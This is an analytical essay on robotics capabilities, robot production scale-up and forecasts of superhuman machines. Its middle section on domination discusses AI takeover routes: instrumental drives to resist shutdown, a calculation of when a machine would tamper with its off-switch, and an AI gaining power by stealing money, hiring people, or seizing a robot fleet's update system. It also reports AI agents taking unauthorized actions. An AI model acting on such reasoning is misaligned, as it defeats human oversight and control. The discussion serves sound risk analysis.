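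Mistakes also become more serious as the work becomes more useful. Cooking involves heat, sharp tools and deadlines, and a robot can't undo a burnt meal. A robot that does 20 small jobs a day with 95% reliability will fail at one of them a day on average. The owner can ignore a crooked towel, but will have to stay at home and supervise if the robot might leave a pan on the stove.

### Paid work and remote operators

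Commercial use is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because a customer has a reason to stop paying when a robot fails. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a quality acceptance rate of 99%. In a 24-hour test, its robot also folded more than 850 napkins without human help. These results depend on the items being uniform. Rivière and Denain found no company selling a service that folds the full range of ordinary clothes.

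Figure's humanoid spent 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where it loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 vehicles. Stanford HAI reports that it ran for more than 1,250 hours, which works out to about 26 hours a week and 72 parts an hour. The robot did real factory work, but it repeated one task, and it would have had to run far longer to replace full-time workers across several shifts. The figures do not include how often people had to intervene.

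The largest deployment of autonomous machines among the public is on the roads. By late 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 robotaxis in major American cities and gave around 450,000 rides a week, or 180 per car. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go gave about 11 million driverless rides that year. These cars are robots in every relevant sense except that they don't handle objects. However, Stanford HAI notes that the services operate in places with generally favourable weather and that remote operators can take over when necessary.

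Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but it acknowledges that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Amazon's Vulcan calls for human help with items it can't handle. Rivière and Denain give no percentage of teleoperated time for any of the commercial robots they describe, so outsiders can't calculate how much work the robots do alone.

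The percentage of time a robot needs an operator largely determines whether it saves labour. At 5%, one person could in theory look after 20 robots, though fewer in practice because several may need help at once. At 50%, one person could look after only two, and if the robots are also half as fast as people, the two robots together would do no more work than the operator could do by hand. Remote control can still be worthwhile where the site is dangerous or the operator earns less than workers there.

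## From superhuman ability to power over the world

A robot could do a job better than people, without ever needing a remote operator, and still have no control over them. To dominate people, machines would need five other things, and greater intelligence would help them get some of these much more than others.

| What domination requires | Whether greater intelligence supplies it |
|---|---|
| Goals that conflict with people's | No, but it makes an existing conflict more dangerous |
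| A workable plan | Mostly, if the system can get the facts it needs |
| Resources such as money, computers and energy | Partly, because it helps to earn or steal what already exists |
| Physical means | Only slowly through factories, or faster by taking over existing machines or paying people |
| Success against resistance | Only if it exceeds what opponents have, including their own AI |

A plan to take power is unusually hard to carry out, though it may look like the easiest requirement to meet because AI systems are improving quickly at long tasks. Nobody can rehearse the plan under real conditions, and people will react to it. A failed attempt is also hard to undo, because an AI system can't make people forget that it tried to copy itself. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker adds that knowledge comes from testing explanations against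 the world, one field at a time, and that running a program faster does not speed up the tests.

### How a harmless goal could lead to conflict

The best-known argument that capable machines would come into conflict with people applies even if nobody gives them a bad goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless their designers take great care. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, is a robot that only plays chess.

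Omohundro assumes that the robot takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. It can't win chess games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal doesn't require it to respect their owners. It would win fewer chess games if somebody changed its goal to winning at checkers, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. It also has a reason to improve its own software, because a better algorithm would help it in every later game. Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement for long by forbidding it, because a capable system would look for a way around the ban.

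Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate goals, including survival and more resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest final goal may not limit the resources an agent seeks. A machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as checking had no downside for it.

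Bostrom attached conditions to his argument that popular versions tend to leave out. An agent that can't easily acquire and use more resources may do better with what it already has. Rivals of similar strength complicate its reasons for acting in ways he thought nobody fully understood. His most extreme predictions, such as a machine that spreads through space, assume a superintelligence with no serious opponents, so they can't show how a machine would defeat its opponents.

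A small calculation shows why these conditions matter. Suppose that a machine's only goal is to finish a task, and that people will switch it off first with probability p. The machine could disable the switch, but with probability q this backfires and people dismantle it. It finishes the task with probability 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone, and with probability 1 − q if it tampers. Tampering is therefore the better choice whenever

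q < p.

If p is 2% and q is 10%, the machine does best to leave the switch alone. If better planning lowers q to 1%, it does best to tamper with the switch, even though its goal hasn't changed.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might turn the Earth into computers to do it. No such disaster occurred when a mathematician produced a proof with Claude in 2026. This is only weak evidence against Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, because Claude had no means of taking over the Earth.

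### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker thinks this fear confuses intelligence with motivation. He compares it to a worry that jets, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off cattle. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Human intelligence evolved through competition, so in people it comes with urges to beat rivals and amass resources. A machine that engineers design need not have those urges.

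Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

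They are right that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate, and Bostrom agrees, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But the argument from instrumental goals does not depend on such a wish. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have no drive to fill in tax returns, he points out, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. Orangutans can also illustrate this argument, because people who clear forests for palm oil usually want only to use the land and have no wish to dominate the orangutans.

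Pinker's other objection is harder to answer. In the standard stories, a machine floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, or turns everything into paperclips. He points out that these stories require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world untested, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple instruction. He is right that a very capable system would probably understand what people meant. But it could understand their wishes without acting on them, just as a swindler often understands his victim's wishes well but doesn't serve them.

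Much of the remaining disagreement is about engineering. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, answered LeCun with the example of a robot that has only one goal, to fetch coffee, and disables anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that designers would put safeguards into the robot's objective, just as car makers put in brakes. In the calculation above, suppose that finishing the task is worth V and that the designers subtract a penalty D for any tampering. The machine now does better to leave the switch alone if

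D > (p − q) × V.

With V at 100, p at 2% and q at 1%, any penalty above 1 is enough, so the safeguard is easy in theory. It is harder in practice because somebody has to define tampering to cover everything the machine might try, including persuading the operator to leave early. Developers also shape a modern AI model's goals through training instead of writing them as a formula, and the training may not include the situation that matters.

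In 2018 Pinker could still write that no AI program had made a move toward taking over the lab. In 2026, AI agents took unauthorized actions on real computer systems. These actions show that a system can exceed its instructions without any evolved urge to dominate, and that the restrictions around it sometimes fail. They don't show that the agents had a lasting aim of gaining power, could have kept their access against determined opposition, or could have run for long without computers and electricity that people supplied.

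### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely mostly on safeguards outside the machine. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they divide "intelligence" into capability and power. For example, a system may be extremely capable at drafting contracts and still have no power to sign one. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations.

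*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long chain of causes between a gain in capability and its effect on society. AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, so people have many chances to intervene. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the chain into four stages. For a household robot, researchers would first find a better training method, and a company would then turn the result into a product. Early owners would learn which chores to trust it with, and insurers and courts would settle who pays when it injures someone. A more intelligent model could greatly shorten the research without speeding up the courts.

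Radiology fits this account well. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them. The magazine Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

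Hospitals adopt new products slowly because they have to follow purchasing rules, run trials and get legal advice. An army at war can skip many of these steps, and an AI system running on stolen computing time would skip all of them. The slow spread of lawful products is therefore good evidence about how quickly AI would affect jobs, but weaker evidence about how quickly a struggle for power would unfold.

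Narayanan and Kapoor also believe people can control advanced AI without first giving it human values. They think this needs no scientific breakthrough and doesn't seem particularly hard. They expect AI to strengthen the people it competes with, so a fair contest would set an AI system against trained teams with AI tools, not people working unaided. Banks, police forces and armies resisting an AI system would have AI too. This would help them less if they all relied on copies of the same model, because they would share its weaknesses.

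Their critics object mainly to the assumption that limits outside the software will hold. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models so capable that today's calculations of what AI cannot do will no longer matter. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

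Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system can't overcome external limits just by improving its own design. This is convincing for some limits, since even a brilliant program can't make concrete set on command or pass a law by itself. But other limits are only habits. For example, a company that fears its competitors can drop a rule that employees must review an AI system's decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. That is a strength, but also a weakness, because the claim that AI has effects only after deployment can be true even if deployment takes six months.

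### How fast factories could build robots

Robots are an external limit that researchers can measure. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study that Epoch AI published in April, suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work. Buyers would then want as many as factories could make. If that happened at the end of 2027, production three years later might look like this:

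| Type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Possible annual rate at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million a central estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |
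| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | No estimate from parts and factories |

Humanoid production has grown very fast, but from almost nothing. Most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, not for work. Denain and Rivière therefore have more trust in the trend for four-legged robots, which companies already use for inspection and security.

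They looked at earlier emergencies to see how a sudden rise in demand affects production. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilization for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber production grew faster still, 4.65-fold a year, but the United States needed four years to build the industry even with enormous government spending. If humanoid production reaches 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, as they assume, the historical rates would bring it to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

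The lower figures in the table come from counting factories and parts. A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so construction would take up much of 2028. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require the floor space of about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Factories make about 3 million of one kind, the planetary reducer, each year. A simple humanoid needs six of them, which gives

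3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

and only if every other industry goes without. This is about 30 times the output of 2025. The next limits are not far above it, with enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras and batteries are no obstacle. Robots with dexterous hands would need many more small gears and motors, and Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. Suppliers can expand, since reducers don't require the clean rooms that chips do, and Denain and Rivière find a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand is strong enough.

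Annual output is not the same as the number of robots in use. For a rough example of how that number might grow, suppose that 100,000 humanoids are working at the end of 2026. This is generous, since the recent trend implies that companies have made fewer than 100,000 in total. If the number doubles every T years, after t years it is

100,000 × 2^(t/T).

| Doubling time | End of 2030 | End of 2036 |
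|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26 million | 105 billion |
| 1 year | 1.6 million | 102 million |
| 2 years | 400,000 | 3.2 million |

The top row ends with about 13 humanoids for every living person, so growth at the recent rate can't last ten years. Growth in the middle row is fast but not absurd. Factories would have to make 51 million humanoids in 2036 alone, even if none wore out, which is about 100 times as many as today's supply of planetary reducers allows. The robot workforce would still be small compared with the billions of people who do physical work, even if each robot worked much longer hours than a person.

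Cost could fall quickly. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts a humanoid at about $100,000 with some 10,000 made each year, and assumes that each doubling of production makes it 20% cheaper. Ten doublings would bring output to about 10 million a year and the cost to

$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700.

A year's output would then cost about $107 billion, which a large government could pay. But Todd also cites cost declines of 5% to 40% per doubling in other industries, and at 5%, each robot would still cost about $60,000.

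All of this depends on robots that can do the work. If robots gain that ability in 2032 instead of 2027, the three years of expansion run to 2035, leaving almost no time within a ten-year forecast for the fleet to do anything. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Both assumptions could make their ranges too low in the long run, but not by much at first, since robots can't staff a factory until people have built many of them.

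### Power without robots

An AI system might not need any of these robots to gain power. Pinker writes that without human cooperation an AGI would be a powerless brain in a vat. He quotes Ramez Naam's argument that an AGI trying to improve its own hardware could design a faster chip in an instant but would still have to obtain the materials, energy and factories to make it.

People often cooperate with strangers for money, however, without asking many questions. An AI system with internet access could sell software, trade, or steal from bank accounts, and then hire people through email and ordinary companies. These workers would already be skilled with their hands. At $50,000 each, $1 billion would pay 20,000 of them for a year, which is more than the number of humanoid robots made worldwide in 2025.

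Persuading people to cooperate could cost less than paying them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. Even if they are right, a system seeking power might rarely need to do that. It could give an official useful advice every day for a year and become the adviser whom nobody overrules, and no decision along the way would have to harm the person making it.

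This path to power also has weak points. Employees can quit, banks can freeze accounts and utilities can cut off a data centre. As the operation grows, more people could notice it. Threats to damage computer networks might make some people obey, but an AI system that brought down the electricity grid would also cut off its own electricity. The path is therefore most plausible where the system's owner profits from its growing influence and so doesn't want to stop it. The path doesn't require superhuman robots, so evidence that robots are clumsy is only weak evidence against it.

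### People who control robots

LeCun and Zador expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they consider this a far more likely danger than machines turning on their makers. They end by imagining a third world war between armies of superintelligent robots that remain "under our command". The danger depends a great deal on who commands the robots. A government that wants to crush its opponents already has the conflicting goal, the money and the buildings, so mediocre robots that follow orders might be enough for it.

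Drones are the nearest form of this danger. An army has little reason to use a legged robot to destroy a vehicle. Industry made about a thousand times as many drones as humanoids in 2025. During the war in Ukraine, production of small drones that pilots steer by video began in workshops without ordinary factory lines and grew to more than 2 million a year.

A military humanoid could in principle also climb stairs, search flats, drive existing vehicles and stand guard, using doors and tools designed for people. A million of them would outnumber the active soldiers of all but a handful of countries, and factories could make that many in a few months at the production rates that Denain and Rivière find plausible for 2030. Powering them would be manageable too. At 600 watts each, they would draw 600 megawatts, about as much as 14 machines like LineShine. But a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run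 down in a little over three hours, so the robots would be much better suited to patrolling a city where they can recharge than to an invasion.

Skill is a larger obstacle. Most of the humanoids in the Beijing firefighting drill failed to finish it, even though no one was attacking them. A military humanoid would face people who throw blankets over its cameras and block the stairs. Other governments would also have robots, which limits what any one army could gain abroad, but a government may face no armed rival at home.

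Robots would matter to political power even if they were no better than human soldiers. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on thousands of people to obey, and at times enough of them have refused that the order failed. With robots, the ruler would need far fewer people to obey. Central control of the robots' software would reduce that number further, because a single update could change how every machine in the fleet behaves. Anyone who gained access to the update system would have the same control over the fleet as the ruler, and so would an AI system that gained access, without having to build any robots.

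## Which forecasts of superhuman machines deserve belief

Moravec recalled in 1999 that experts in the 1950s had expected robots to clean floors and mow lawns within a decade or two. Such robots arrived decades late. A forecast deserves more trust if the forecaster defines the outcome, offers evidence for it and has little to gain from it. It also deserves more trust if earlier forecasts by the same person or method came true.

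### Moravec's two timetables

Moravec's separate forecasts for hardware and robots turned out very differently. In his 1998 paper, he expected cheap machines to have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. In 2004, he gave a more precise forecast that a $1,000 personal computer would reach 10^14 operations per second by about 2030.

That forecast is roughly on course. The $10,000 V100 chip could already reach that speed in 2020. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, the same speed will cost

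$10,000 × 0.5^(10/2.5) = $625

by 2030. This flatters him a little, because a chip is not a whole computer and the V100 reaches that speed only with low-precision numbers. Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, also found that hardware prices were in line with his earlier estimates.

Moravec's first forecasts gave much earlier dates, but they assumed a major effort. He recalls thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a brain-equivalent machine in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take about 20 years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on their projects. Nobody made either effort, so these forecasts were never tested. In the mid-1980s he began to extrapolate the falling price of computing instead, and his hardware forecasts since then have done well.

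His forecast was also more cautious than his own data implied. In 1999 he wrote that a personal computer needed a millionfold increase in power, or about 20 doublings, and that this would take 30 or 40 years. Computing power for a given price had been doubling every year, and at that rate the increase would have been complete by 2019. Grace notes that by 2009 he had "lengthened" his prediction to another 20 or 30 years. But the 1999 and 2009 predictions both give 2029 to 2039, so the 2009 prediction was later only than the more optimistic date in his 1998 paper.

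His robot timetable did badly from the start. He expected that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He thought they would need 5,000 MIPS. Home computers had about 10,000 MIPS by 2009, according to his own update, but the robots did not arrive on time. According to Epoch AI's 2026 review, robots could still take out the trash only in a laboratory and with significant limits.

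Moravec did foresee the robot vacuum cleaner very well, describing a machine that would fit under furniture, learn its way around a home and return to a docking station. A company that Brooks co-founded has since put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Moravec expected such success to pay for cleaning robots with arms, then for larger robots that could do many chores. The mass market developed, but it did not lead to either kind of robot.

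This counts against his assumption that ability follows computing power. A defender could answer that he underestimated the brain's computing power, perhaps by the factor of 10,000 that newer retina programs suggest. That would excuse his robot forecast but undermine his hardware forecast, because a figure that much higher requires about 13 more doublings. At 2.5 years each, they would delay cheap brain-equivalent hardware from about 2030 to the 2060s.

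His method gives little reason to trust his forecast of robots with human intellect by 2040, because the first of his four generations of robots is already at least 16 years late. He also expected abstract reasoning to come in the last generation, after robots had mastered simple chores, and AI systems have developed in nearly the opposite order. Robots could still reach human level by 2040, but probably through training methods he did not foresee.

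### Musk's dates for Optimus

Elon Musk has given many dates for Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* (Krisher and O'Brien, 2022) reports an early one, and *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans* (The Independent) gives two others. *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (International Business Times, 2026) covers his production promise for 2025 and the date he gave at Davos in January 2026. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) gives the October date. *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (MarketBeat, 2026) and *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips* (Fakti) cover Tesla's annual meeting in December.

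| When Musk spoke | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First production models could be available in 2023 | Missed |
| Autumn 2022 | People can probably buy one in three to five years | Open until autumn 2027 |
| 2024 | Sales in 2026 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Tesla will build 10,000 in 2025 | Missed; a year later he spoke of several hundred |
| January 2026 | First commercial deliveries by 2027 | Open |
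| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |
| December 2026 | A useful robot at scale around the last quarter of 2027; customers can probably get one in about a year | Open |

Musk's vaguest forecast, the range he gave in 2022, has held up best. If Tesla starts deliveries at the end of 2027, he will have missed the end of that range by only a few months. The target also stayed in 2027 throughout 2026, which is a good sign. But in October he described the first customers as companies with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs, while in 2022 he spoke of people buying a robot.

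Musk's record on robotaxis is similar. In 2019 he promised a fleet of autonomous taxis by the end of 2020, but Tesla was still testing them in late 2022. By December 2026 the service was running in four Texas cities, about six years late. It may still have needed human drivers then, since Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that every Tesla taxi had one inside or in a car right behind it. Tesla has delivered some of what Musk promised, but his dates are poor evidence of when it will deliver.

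Musk acknowledged on the October earnings call that Tesla still had to solve the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability, including making sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month. Tesla has no fleet of robots collecting data, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks. Tesla therefore still had to do much of the training that the 2027 date depends on.

The hands are the hardest part. Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder* reports that Musk called fine motor skills "shockingly difficult" and complained that touch sensors can break after a few thousand cycles. A hand that grips something every ten seconds reaches 3,000 cycles in a little over eight hours of work.

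Musk made a far bolder claim on a podcast in January 2026. Asked when Optimus would be better than the best surgeons, he answered "Three years", and added that there would probably be more great Optimus surgeons than human surgeons on Earth. That sets a deadline of January 2029, but he did not say which operations he meant or how to compare the results. In support he mentioned the shortage of great surgeons and the long time it takes to train one, which are reasons for hospitals to want such a robot but don't show that Tesla can make it.

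His later statements make the claim even less plausible. If the first outside customers get their robots at the end of 2027, only about a year will remain before the deadline. In October he also said that nobody had shown a robot combining precision and force, as in driving a small screw into wood. Orthopaedic surgeons regularly need that combination to drive screws into bone.

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that the claim was "not credible". His best argument is that comparing outcomes would take years. Suppose 1% of patients die after an operation when the best surgeons perform it, and 0.5% when robots do. A trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Doctors would then have to repeat the trial for other operations.

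Caplan's other arguments are weaker. He said that patients vary too much for accurate programming, but developers now train robots on examples instead of writing instructions for every case. He also said that robot drivers could not handle city streets safely, although Waymo was already giving hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. Even so, his conclusion is much better supported than Musk's. Caplan also does not sell robots, while Musk told shareholders in December that Optimus might eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, a figure he called a rough guess.

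### Huang's "This year"

At the CES trade show in January 2026, someone asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how long humanoid robots would take to reach human-level ability. He answered, "This year" (Jacobs 2026, *Jensen Huang is calling it*). Huang did not define human-level ability, but by December his forecast was wrong by any ordinary definition, since Tesla's humanoids lacked satisfactory hands and other robots were mostly still much slower than people at handling objects.

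In the same session he gave reasons to doubt his own answer. He said that hands and motor technology are hard, and that robots need a sense of touch as well as eyes. He expected walking and other whole-body movement to improve first, then large movements and grasping, and fine dexterity last. People who quote only his answer, "This year," leave out this more useful forecast. Events in 2026 fit that order well, since humanoids ran faster than any person but still struggled with household objects.

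Nvidia sells the chips that many robots use, and at the show it introduced Cosmos, a platform for training robots in simulation. A short timeline helps it sell both products, although that doesn't make Huang's forecast wrong.

### What Wang Xingxing said

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree, a Chinese company that shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026, he forecast when humanoid robots might reach a "ChatGPT moment", and news reports give very different versions of what he said. Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026) gives only two to three years, "under ideal conditions". The Chinese transcript in Sina's *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻* (2026) gives his full sentence, in which he hoped it might take two to three years if things went fast, and perhaps five or even ten if they went slowly.

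Both figures refer to what he called the "ChatGPT moment" for robots, when a robot can follow spoken or written instructions and complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings. This is the clearest definition any robot maker here has offered, although someone would still have to choose the tasks and settings.

It is also a long way from superhuman. A robot that met the standard exactly and failed at everything in the remaining settings would complete

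0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

of all tasks. Wang's definition also sets no limit on how long a chore may take. If his fast case comes true, robots will become broadly useful around 2028 or 2029, but they may still be slower and less reliable than people.

His dates have moved in both directions. According to United Daily News (2025), he said in August 2025 that it would take two to three years in the fast case and three to five in the slow case, and was very unlikely to take more than ten. Insider.gr's *Unitree*, citing Bloomberg, reports that at the same conference he put the industry one to three years from its ChatGPT moment. A year later, his fast case was still two to three years away, and his slow case had moved further into the future.

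In October 2026, he became much more optimistic. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reports that he expected the turning point within a year or two, and thought GPT-7, due in 2027, might completely solve the current bottlenecks. He said his biggest mistake had been "not believing in AI enough". Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026) reports that at another conference, in Hangzhou, he gave 2027 as the earliest date and a range of one to three years.

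Wang explained the change by saying that Unitree had tried GPT-6 on all kinds of robots and that the results were "actually very good". But the reports contain no success rates, and two months earlier he had described a problem that a better language model may not solve. In a fixed setting, he said, a well-trained robot can succeed nearly 100% of the time, but its success rate drops sharply if the objects or surroundings change a little. It gets the general movement right and then fails in the last few centimetres or millimetres, because it can't correct its grip by touch.

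He also has a large financial interest. Unitree's shares began trading the day before his August speech and closed 460% above the offer price. Yet the company told investors in the autumn that humanoid robots were at an early stage of commercialization, with uncertain technology and demand. Companies may face legal trouble for understating such risks, so this warning is more informative than a conference speech. The longer range he gave in August fits both the warning and his own account of the problem better than the October dates do.

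### The sceptics' record

Brooks published a list of dated predictions about robots, AI, cars and space travel on 1 January 2018, and has scored them every year since without changing their wording. He gave most events a "no earlier than" year, a "by" year or both. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

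Few forecasters have kept such an open record, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. Brooks predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. He will be right if it comes in 2028, in 2060 or never. Many such successes show that he was not too pessimistic, but they do not show that he can predict when something will happen.

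Brooks's "by" dates are a harder test, and their results are mixed. He expected a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and large language models fitted that in 2023, although he admits he had no idea it would be them. He expected space companies to fly tourists on short trips more than once a week by 2026, and that did not happen. He also predicted that a major city would reserve a large area for driverless cars by 2031, but he concedes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that this prediction is "in grave danger".

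In the same post he declared two robot predictions correct 18 months early, one about care for the elderly and the other about a robot that carries a package from a vehicle to just inside a front door. He had seen no convincing demonstration of either. He is probably right, but scoring a prediction early leaves out any late surprise, which is a bigger problem when he is scoring himself. He admits that he already missed one surprise, the rise in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket from 46 to 582 in eight years.

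In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks makes his main forecast about humanoids: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." The date is clear, but "pathetic" is not a measurable standard. A better version would name a few tasks, such as tying a shoelace or plugging in a connector by feel, and set a maximum time for each. Without such a test, Brooks and his critics could watch the same robot in 2036 and disagree about who was right.

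The forecast is also somewhat at odds with one from 2018, when he expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped for them by 2040. Both forecasts can be true if such hands arrive between 2036 and 2040, or if a hand can count as dexterous and still be pathetic compared with a person's. Like the makers of humanoids, he also has a commercial interest in selling robots.

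Other sceptics have been less accurate, so caution about AI does not guarantee a good forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

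This finding is compatible with Brooks's good record. The experts underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests, while Brooks mostly predicts when companies will put working machines into ordinary use. For example, a laboratory robot might match human hands in 2033, before any company can sell one that survives a year of work. That result alone would not prove Brooks wrong, because his forecast is about hands that are ready for use.

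Global Times reports that the research firm Gartner made a more measurable forecast in January 2026. Gartner predicted that by 2028 fewer than 20 companies worldwide would have moved humanoids into production-stage work in manufacturing and supply chains, citing the robots' cost and their limited dexterity, adaptability and battery life. Companies had far to go in 2025, when more than 85% of the humanoids in use were for performances, education, data collection or guided tours, according to IDC, another research firm. Counting companies will show in 2028 whether Gartner was right, though a single company with 100,000 working humanoids would matter more than 20 companies with 100 each.

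### Forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of general AI range from the next few years to the next century, largely because they describe different events. The figures from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, come from its question list of 26 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The AI Futures Project, which expects rapid progress, gave its range in 2025.

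| Source | What has to happen | Physical work | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI systems begin recursive self-improvement | No | 2027–2035 | A range, not a median |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes tests of conversation, reading and school mathematics, and learns a video game | No | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests and can assemble a complicated model car | One task | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
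| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2047 | Only if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | No | 2050 | Only if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
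| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2116 | The same |

On Metaculus, the harder definition moves the forecast date by about four years. It includes only one robot task, done at a table with written instructions, so a system could pass without being able to carry laundry upstairs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's date for experts is more than 17 years later still, even though its definition leaves out physical work. One reason is the word "every" in that definition. If AI had an independent 95% chance of surpassing the professionals in each of 100 occupations by a certain date, its chance of surpassing them in all 100 would be about 0.6%. The real chance would be higher because progress in one occupation usually helps in others, but the date still depends on the last occupation in which AI surpasses the professionals.

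The condition matters too. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If the middle date is 2050 in that case, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions. But it means that the median expert did not consider AGI by 2050 more likely than not, although a quick reading of the date suggests otherwise.

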